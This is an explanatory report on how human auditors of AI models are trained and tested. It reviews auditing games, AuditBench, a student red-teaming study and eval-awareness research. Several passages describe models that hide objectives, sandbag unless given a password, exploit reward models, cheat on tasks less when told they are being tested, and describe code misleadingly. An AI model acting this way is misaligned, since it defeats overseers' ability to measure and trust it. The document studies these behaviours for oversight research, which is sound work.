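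In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four human teams a model with a secret objective. It had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which developers often use to score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt it from a public model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their copy ends an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries, because it has learned that reward models favour film recommendations.

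*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the game found the objective. Methods from the game also informed Anthropic's later audits of production models. But the game included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often teams would raise false alarms, and teams that suspected every model of hiding something would have looked just as good.

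The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a game that measured both. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the hidden fault was sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. A red team of three or four people trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give any of the five odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

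The auditors, also a team of three or four, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three honest models, largely because the harmless habits looked suspicious. They would have got three right by calling every model honest. In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but judged the other one honest, and classified two of the five models correctly.

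The practice round may have misled the auditors. Before the real game, the two teams played a trial in which the red team made only a token effort. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked on these simpler models, although the auditors missed one of the two sandbaggers, and they learned how they had done. Taylor and colleagues blame the later failure on relying too heavily on those two methods. They don't claim that the trial caused this, and one team's results can't show whether it did. Still, a course that uses only easy models could give its graduates the same misplaced confidence.

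Both games together involved ten models and one team of auditors, too few to calculate a reliable detection rate. Audit games are also hard to repeat with people, because a player who has learned the answer can't play the same game again.

### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

To get around this, *AuditBench* replaces the human players with an AI agent. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, then submits ten guesses about what is wrong with it and succeeds if any of them is right. This score would greatly overstate the usefulness of a working auditor who reported ten suspicions, nine of them false.

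The researchers planted the same 14 behaviours in four ways. They trained a model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to make it less likely to confess. The agent's success rate, averaged over different sets of tools, ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on the combination.

That makes scores from audit games hard to interpret. A trainee who finds nine of ten planted objectives may be very good, or may have been given easy models. Some tools that helped the agent with the easier models made it do worse on the harder ones, so a trainee could also learn a method that works only on the kind of model the course uses.

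It isn't clear whether natural faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones. *AuditBench* suggests that planted faults may be easier, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be spread more widely through it. Taylor and colleagues see arguments both ways. A model that a red team has directly trained to conceal something may be harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident. A model that learned on its own when to hide its abilities might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might adapt to whatever the auditors tried. The evidence on planted and natural software bugs is similarly mixed.

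The answer key can also be incomplete, as with real transcripts that already contain faults, because the models in *AuditBench* kept any bad habits they already had. Claude Sonnet wrote the example conversations that half of the models were trained on, and another Claude model did the auditing. Any way of showing a behaviour that Claude wouldn't write is therefore missing from that half, and the auditing agent never had to recognise it.

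Some of the skill probably carries over to natural faults. An auditor has to turn scattered evidence into a guess about what is wrong, whether or not somebody planted the fault. The AI agent was often bad at this. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent had summaries that described exactly this, but it mistook the behaviour for sycophancy. Another model cheated on programming tests. One of the agent's tools pointed towards competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Practice at this step seems more likely to help with natural faults than practice at spotting the traces of a particular training method, although no one has tested this with people.

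### How suggestions steer an audit

In one arrangement, the *AuditBench* agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri, the automated auditor described earlier, had held with the model. With the summaries, the agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Its successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs on models that defer to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 on models that withhold information to protect animals.

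When the agent read the summaries, it relied on them instead of investigating for itself. It questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to check ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which it almost never raised on its own. Petri's standard instructions concentrate on a fairly narrow range of situations, many of them opportunities for sabotage, so the audit had the same gaps as Petri's suggestions.

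Park and colleagues watched 71 students from one American university course use suggestions of this kind. Most of the students had never done any red-teaming. In a short lesson, the researchers showed them the software, explained a list of eight failure types and demonstrated one or two attacks on an AI shopping assistant. The students then spent 12 minutes looking for failures with AI help and 12 minutes without it. About half had the AI help first.

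Three AI agents helped the auditor. A scenario generator suggested messages to send to the shopping assistant, a detector read the conversation and flagged possible failures, and a third agent drafted the report. The auditor could edit or reject anything they produced.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Attempts the auditor judged successful | 11 | 51 |
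| Attack strategies tried, per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried, per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types covered, per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Auditors who tried each strategy (median) | 10 | 21.5 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty auditors had more success with help, six had less, and the other 35 found nothing with or without it. Part of the overall gain may come from a change in standards, because auditors judged whether their own attempts had succeeded, and in the assisted half they did so after a detector had pointed to a possible failure. No independent expert marked the conversations, so the study can't show whether auditors found more failures or became more willing to call something a failure.

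The figures on variety are more informative. With the generator's help, each auditor tried more strategies, and more auditors tried the ones that only two or three people had thought of alone. But the group as a whole didn't find new kinds of attack, since the unaided group had already used every strategy and covered every failure type. The small increase in failure types per auditor could be due to chance. The study was also unlikely to reveal a kind of failure that the researchers had left out, because everyone sorted failures into the same eight categories.

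Twenty-four students said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not otherwise have had, while six said the suggestions held them back. One noticed that messages written later without the generator had the same style as the generated ones. The help and the constraint may have the same cause, since an example that helps a beginner with no ideas also narrows the search of someone who already has an idea.

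There is slight evidence that students learned from the suggestions. Messages they wrote themselves while they had AI help succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for messages written in the unaided half. But they chose when to write their own, and the detector may have influenced these verdicts too. A better test, using the same data, would compare the unaided results of the 36 students who had AI help first with those of the 35 who started alone. The result would be rough because there were only 11 unaided successes in total.

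### When the auditor agrees with the detector

The detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, or 89%. The auditor recorded the same type of failure as the detector in 96% of these attempts, and the same severity in 81%. Auditors submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

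The auditors did use some judgement, even though this looks like near-total deference. They counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, so they must have declined to count at least 224 of the detector's flags as successful attacks. They seem to have overruled the detector on whether an attack had worked but kept its labels and wording, which are most of what later readers of the reports will see.

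Park and colleagues' software also has a dashboard for the specialists who review the audits. When the auditor's judgment differs from the detector's output, the dashboard shows both. A collection of these disagreements would make good teaching material, but the auditor has usually seen the detector's output before settling on a judgment, so there may be few disagreements to record. The two differed on the type of failure in just 11 of the flagged attempts.

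The agreement is more worrying because the generator, the detector, the report writer and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5. If Gemini has a blind spot, the assistant may make a mistake that the generator doesn't suggest looking for and the detector doesn't flag. Only the student could then catch it, after a brief lesson and with 12 minutes to work. The study had no set of known failures to check against, so it can't show how often this happened.

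Park and colleagues interviewed four specialists in evaluating AI for online shops, who raised the same concern although no result had prompted it. They had begun to see the auditing agents as another system they had to audit. One warned that generated prompts "converge upon averages". Others asked when the attack strategies had last been updated, and wanted to be able to replay a successful attack after a fix.

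### What people add to automated red-teaming

On WeAudit, the platform where 45 users examined an image generator, auditors get help from other people. They go through six activities: exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying. They can also see worked examples and what other users have tried. Park and colleagues adopted much of this structure but replaced the other auditors with AI agents.

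Suggestions from other people can anchor an auditor too, but a crowd draws on more sources of ideas than a single model does. WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and practitioners who read their reports considered them good enough to act on. One reason, according to earlier research cited by Park and colleagues, is that what people notice depends partly on their own experience and identity, so a mixed group notices more. Public events can do this on a larger scale. At the DEF CON hacking conference, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from several companies.

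Fully automated red teams are faster and can try far more attacks, but the same body of research finds that they miss harms specific to a field and may repeat the blind spots of the models they test. In a rough comparison from the shopping study, messages from the generator worked 19.1% of the time and messages that assisted students wrote themselves worked 12.9% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance. Ten students thought their own prompts were more creative or effective.

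So the success rates give no clear reason to prefer either approach. As a group, the unaided students produced as much variety as the assisted ones, but individually they produced less. A company with a lone auditor may therefore gain a good deal from a generator's list. A large and varied team gains less, and could lose some of its variety if everyone reads the same suggestions first. Park and colleagues leave open whether auditors who use such a tool for a long time become more alike.

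Military red teams have worried about a similar problem for much longer. They exist largely to challenge their own side's plans, and the US Army teaches them that groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too readily, is one of the main things to guard against. One of the simplest techniques it teaches is to have everyone think about a question and write down an answer before anybody speaks, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't set the direction for the rest.

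The Army's technique preserves differences of opinion that already exist, so it would help an audit team whose members would otherwise read a detector's verdict before forming their own. It wouldn't help much if they had all trained on the same generated cases, because they could work separately and still write down the same wrong answer.

### Who decides what the trainees look for

None of these exercises is a full course, but in each, as in a course, somebody decides which failures matter, finds or builds the cases, and judges the results.

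| Exercise | Who chose the failures | Where the cases came from | How success was judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game | The organisers | One specially trained model | Whether a team found the objective |
| Taylor and colleagues' game | The red team, within set rules | Five specially trained models | Verdicts, stated confidence and evidence, marked by a referee |
| *AuditBench* | The researchers | 56 specially trained models | Whether any of ten guesses was right |
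| Park and colleagues' class | The researchers listed eight types, and students chose among them | Live conversations with a shopping assistant | The student's own verdict |

The exercises with reliable answers used planted faults. Only one exercise used natural faults, and it had no reliable answers, so none of them tested people on confirmed natural failures. A training team would most want results from such a test, since only those would show whether the practice prepares people for the job.

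The sandbagging game had the most demanding marking. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was guilty and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee found clear. For training, the student's own verdict is the weakest of the four measures, because a student who has learned the wrong idea of a failure will mark their own work by it.

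### Models that suspect a test

A trainee who practises on a live model learns partly from its behaviour, which may differ from its behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often say they recognise a test and guess at its purpose, and occasionally change their behaviour as a result.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may not by itself change its behavior much. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

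Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose, or a false one, shifted their results substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that treats an exercise as a test of whether it can finish the task might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. Trainees who practised on such an exercise would see too many failures of that kind.

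Trainees could also see too few cases of cheating. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If 20 trainees each watched one run of Fable 5.2, about seven would see it cheat if the prompt lacked that sentence, and one or two if the prompt included it.

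The post describes a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and its author calls the findings very tentative. They fit with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added sentence mentions both the benchmark and what it measures. Together the two studies suggest that a training team can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave better, or always worse, when they are being tested, because the direction depends on what the model believes the test is about.

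Reading the model's reasoning is a partial remedy, since any suspicions the model writes down can warn the auditor. But this may become less reliable. Automatic monitors typically review an agent's actions together with the reasoning text it uses to plan them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow such monitoring are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's account, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they expected. A course that teaches people to find failures mainly by reading a model's reasoning could therefore become outdated quickly.

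A model that seems to be behaving well can mislead even an experienced reader. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks, the grading software flagged only a few runs for cheating. Cheating appeared so rare that these flags looked like grading errors, but a closer look showed they were correct. Fable had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was large enough to change what the solutions did.

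## How to build and test a training programme that stays independent

A language model is useful for varying practice cases, but it shouldn't decide which failures a course covers or which answers are right. Dividing the work this way leads to a five-step programme. Nobody has tested the programme as a whole, so the table rates the support for each step separately.

| Step | Route of error it blocks | Main cost | Strength of support |
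|---|---|---|---|
| Take failure types from real incidents and outside experts | Coverage gaps | Access to confidential logs, experts' time | Moderate for realistic cases, untested for learning |
| Use AI to vary the cases | Practice that is too predictable | Reading whole transcripts for artefact cues | Weak, mainly one small flight experiment |
| Have people or automatic checks fix the answer keys | Inherited errors | Building test environments, slow expert judgements | Strong for accurate keys, indirect for learning |
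| Include practice on real cases without AI | Artefact cues and dependence on AI suggestions | Few cases, each slow to label | Mixed |
| Keep back real failures for a final test | Blocks none, but can reveal all of them | Confirmed failures that the course can't then teach | Strong in principle, untried with auditors |

### Building the course

The team begins with incident reports, complaints and logs, and groups the failures they describe by the check that would have caught them. The false "Done", for example, belongs with other cases where an auditor must compare where the agent sent its work with where it was needed. A broad type such as "false claims of success" would be nearly useless, because a library containing only scenarios about skipped tests would seem to cover it.

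Outside experts then add failures missing from the records. They should write their lists before seeing the generator's, because its suggestions can steer their ideas. Consulting experts takes time. Park and colleagues held 15 consultations with three practitioners over four months to design their auditing software. Further consultations led them to sort the results by product as well as by failure type, because the same failure can matter more for one product than for another. An audit course could include the right failures but show them only in settings where they do little harm.

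Next, an ordinary program picks the type of failure, the setting and the point where the evidence appears, and the model writes the rest. For coding work, it is safer to stage the situation. The team sets up a project whose pull request tracks a contributor's copy, gives an agent the job and keeps the log. The log becomes a faulty case if the agent makes the mistake and a sound one if it doesn't. The tools' behaviour is then real rather than invented by the generator, and the sound cases are naturally untidy.

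For a staged case, a script can compare the two branches and set the answer key. Other verdicts, such as whether "reviewed the files" overstates a partial review, need judgement. Two people should decide these separately, without seeing the generator's answer. If they can't agree, the team can drop the case or teach it as unsettled. Yang and colleagues could not resolve about one in seven of the disputed claims they examined, so the team should expect some unsettled cases.

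Some practice should use real transcripts, with no AI suggestions or detector. Trainees write down a verdict and a reason before they see anyone else's, which gives the team a record of any false rules the trainees have learned. The evidence for this step is mixed. The Turkish students who practised with ordinary ChatGPT did worse when they later had to work alone, but in the tissue experiments, starting alone did not protect people from bad advice later. A warning that the scenarios may contain mistakes is easy to add and may help a little, but it can't replace any of these steps.

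The team has to set aside the failures for the final test before anyone writes a scenario. Recent incidents are best, because older public ones may be in the generator's training data. The test also needs transcripts without failures, so that trainees can't pass by flagging everything. Retesting trainees some weeks later would show whether the skill lasts. New model releases bring new failures, so the team will need to replace both the scenario library and the test regularly.

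### Where the programme is weakest

Human experts have blind spots too, and several experts can share one, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did with their geometry. Two teams can get a rough idea of what they are missing by searching the same transcripts separately. Suppose one team finds 30 faults, the other finds 25, and 20 of these are the same. The second team found 20 of the first team's 30, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all faults, the total is about

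30 × 25 / 20 = 37.5

Together the teams found 35 faults, so they probably missed two or three. This estimate assumes that the teams' misses are unrelated. If both teams overlook the same difficult faults, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Teams with different training and employers are a better choice, though even they may have learned the same wrong rule.

A more serious weakness of incident records is that they contain only failures somebody noticed. The remedy is to take a random sample of ordinary transcripts, including ones nobody complained about, and check every claim in them. Although this takes a lot of work and will find few examples of rare failures, it is the only step here designed to find failures nobody has reported.

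A team might also hope that a second model will catch the generator's wrong answer keys. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how much this helps. Let F be the share of cases that both models get wrong, and p the error rate of the more accurate one. The share of that model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing is

C = 1 − F/p

If two models are each wrong on 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, close to what Hossain and colleagues found for leading models, then by the joint-failure formula both are wrong on about 4.8% of cases. The second model would therefore expose about 40% of the wrong keys (C) and agree with the rest.

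Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to prove that two models share errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. A training team could try this on a candidate generator and the audited model before paying for any labels. But a low count of shared contradictions doesn't show that shared errors are rare, because the test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

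They also trained software to pick out shared errors among the claims that two models accept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. The software might help a team decide which answer keys people should check first, but it can't show that the rest are correct.

### Measuring what the library leaves out

To measure coverage, the team needs incidents that were not used to build the library. Two people sort each incident into the library's types, with "none of these" as an option. Without that option, the sorting can't show where the library has gaps. Park and colleagues included an "Other" label for attack strategies but not for their eight failure types.

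If 9 of 60 incidents fit no type in the library, the best estimate is that the library doesn't cover 15% of reported failures, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%. Narrowing that interval to about five points either side would take roughly 200 incidents. These figures assume that the incidents are independent, so twenty complaints about one faulty update count as a single incident.

The team would add the missing types to the library. All 60 incidents would then fit, but this wouldn't show that coverage was complete, because the team had used those same incidents to fill the gaps. The best check is a new sample. Even if all 60 incidents in that sample fit the library, up to about 5% of incidents overall could still fall outside it.

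Without a new sample, the team can estimate how often failures of entirely new types will appear. The Good-Turing estimate, which statisticians also use for animal species and words that a sample has missed, is

chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of incidents

To see why, we can treat one of the 60 incidents, picked at random, as if it hadn't happened yet. Its type would be missing from the other 59 only if that type occurs once in the log. If six types each occur once, the chance is 6/60, or 10%. This figure is also uncertain. If three other types each occur twice, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from almost zero to about 21%.

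The Good-Turing estimate covers types missing from the incident log, but the library may already contain some of them. To estimate what is missing from both, the team counts only the types that occurred once in the log and were not in the original library. If four of the six types that occurred once were not in the library, about 4/60, or 7%, of future incidents would still be uncovered after the team had added every type in the log.

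These figures count only reported failures, so the true gap may be much larger. Suppose people notice half of the failures that the library covers but only a tenth of those it leaves out, perhaps because they learned what to look for from the same material. Failures that fit no type, which make up 15% of reports, would then make up 47% of all failures. Checking a random sample of ordinary transcripts would give a better estimate, though the checkers can miss failures too.

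### A trial with three groups

Coverage figures describe only the scenarios, so a team still needs a trial to find out what trainees learn from them. The team would randomly assign trainees to AI-written cases, expert-written cases or no practice cases. All three groups would get the same short briefing on the job, and the two practice groups would train for the same number of hours. Everyone would take a test before the training, because some trainees may already share the model's mistakes.

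Before training starts, the researchers have to identify the generator's blind spots. They ask it many times for lists of failures and record which types of confirmed failure it never produces. They also have it judge confirmed cases and record which types it gets wrong. The people who write the expert cases must not see these results, or they could aim the course at the generator's weaknesses.

The final test uses three types of real failure: those the AI-written course teaches correctly, those it leaves out, and those its answer key gets wrong. The table uses invented miss rates to show how the results would distinguish omissions from errors in the answer key.

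| Failures in the test | No practice | Expert-written cases | AI-written cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught correctly by the AI-written course | 40% | 20% | 20% | Both courses work |
| Left out of the AI-written course | 40% | 20% | 40% | Coverage gap |
| Wrong in the AI-written course's key | 40% | 20% | 55% | Inherited error |

With a coverage gap, trainees get no better at catching the missing type of failure, while an inherited error makes them worse at it than people who had no practice. Real results may be harder to interpret, because trainees who have learned to look in one place could also get worse at noticing failures elsewhere without having learned a false rule. Their written reasons would help distinguish these two causes. "The push succeeded, so the job is done" is a false rule, whereas a reason that never mentions the push suggests that the trainee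 didn't look. Transcripts without faults would help identify trainees who have merely become reluctant to flag anything, since they will raise fewer false alarms as well as miss more faults of every type.

The trial has to be large enough to detect the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 40% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170 judgements

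The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but answers from the same trainee tend to resemble each other. If each trainee judges ten faulty cases and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

That makes about 323 judgements, or 33 trainees per group and 99 in all. If the researchers want to compare every pair of groups and correct for the three comparisons, they need 44 per group.

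A correlation of 0.1 may be much too low for inherited errors, because someone who has learned a false rule will apply it repeatedly. In the second of Vicente and Matute's 2023 tissue experiments, the spread in people's error rates after they lost the AI's help implies a correlation of about 0.6. At that level, each group would need about 109 trainees. The researchers could measure the correlation in a small pilot before choosing the group size.

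Testing time is another constraint. At ten minutes per transcript, a trainee would need ten hours to review ten failures of each sort and 30 sound transcripts. If the correlation is 0.1, halving the number of cases would mean recruiting 48 trainees per group instead of 33. The researchers should also draw each trainee's cases from a larger pool, because a result based on the same ten failures might not hold for other failures.

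To establish a coverage gap, the researchers should test whether training helped less with the types missing from the training than with the ones it taught correctly. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that training had no effect, because with 33 trainees per group, the margin of error on a difference in miss rates is about ten percentage points either way.

A trial like this deliberately lets some trainees learn from faulty keys, so the researchers would have to correct the errors before anyone audits a real system. They could also give a fourth group the same AI-written cases with corrected keys. If the extra misses disappeared in that group, the faulty keys would be the likely cause.

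### What laws and standards require

Current rules do not require anything like this programme. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The duty on automation bias concerns the output of the system being supervised, not wrong judgements that an overseer learned earlier from another model's practice cases.

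Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 26 doesn't specify what the training must contain or how to test it. Vicente and Matute's (2026) study of warnings notes that current legislation doesn't define the competencies overseers need. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

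For some biometric systems, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Two people who took the same faulty course could meet this requirement and still make the same mistake.

An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. For some of those products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems must now cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, so they could address training material.

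The same law weakened Article 4, which already applies and concerns staff's general knowledge of AI. Employers used to have to ensure this knowledge, but now they only have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

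The Act's independence rules apply mainly to notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 31* page, these bodies must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Their assessors may not help to design or market high-risk systems, and must have relevant knowledge and experience. But an assessor could meet these requirements after learning the job entirely from scenarios written by the provider's own model.

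ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, the procedures a company uses to govern its AI. Auditors at these organisations mostly examine procedures, so the standard is only partly relevant to people who search transcripts for failures. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the standard's main clauses on staff. Auditors need at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, including a year with AI, as well as at least 24 hours of training in this type of audit and supervised audit experience. The clauses do not specify where practice cases should come from, and none of the headings in the standard's table of contents mentions training material.

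The standard's impartiality rules bar certifiers from advising their clients or doing their clients' internal audits. The older general standard it builds on lists training as a possible threat to impartiality, alongside finances, contracts and marketing. This probably refers to training that a certifier sells to clients, rather than the material its own auditors learned from.

That older standard also contains the most useful requirement for a training team, which is that a certifier must assess its auditors' competence and show that its assessment methods are effective. An experienced colleague must watch a new auditor at work, but a colleague with the same blind spot will miss the same errors. A test on confirmed failures that neither of them has seen would be better evidence, and these clauses don't prevent a certifier from using one.
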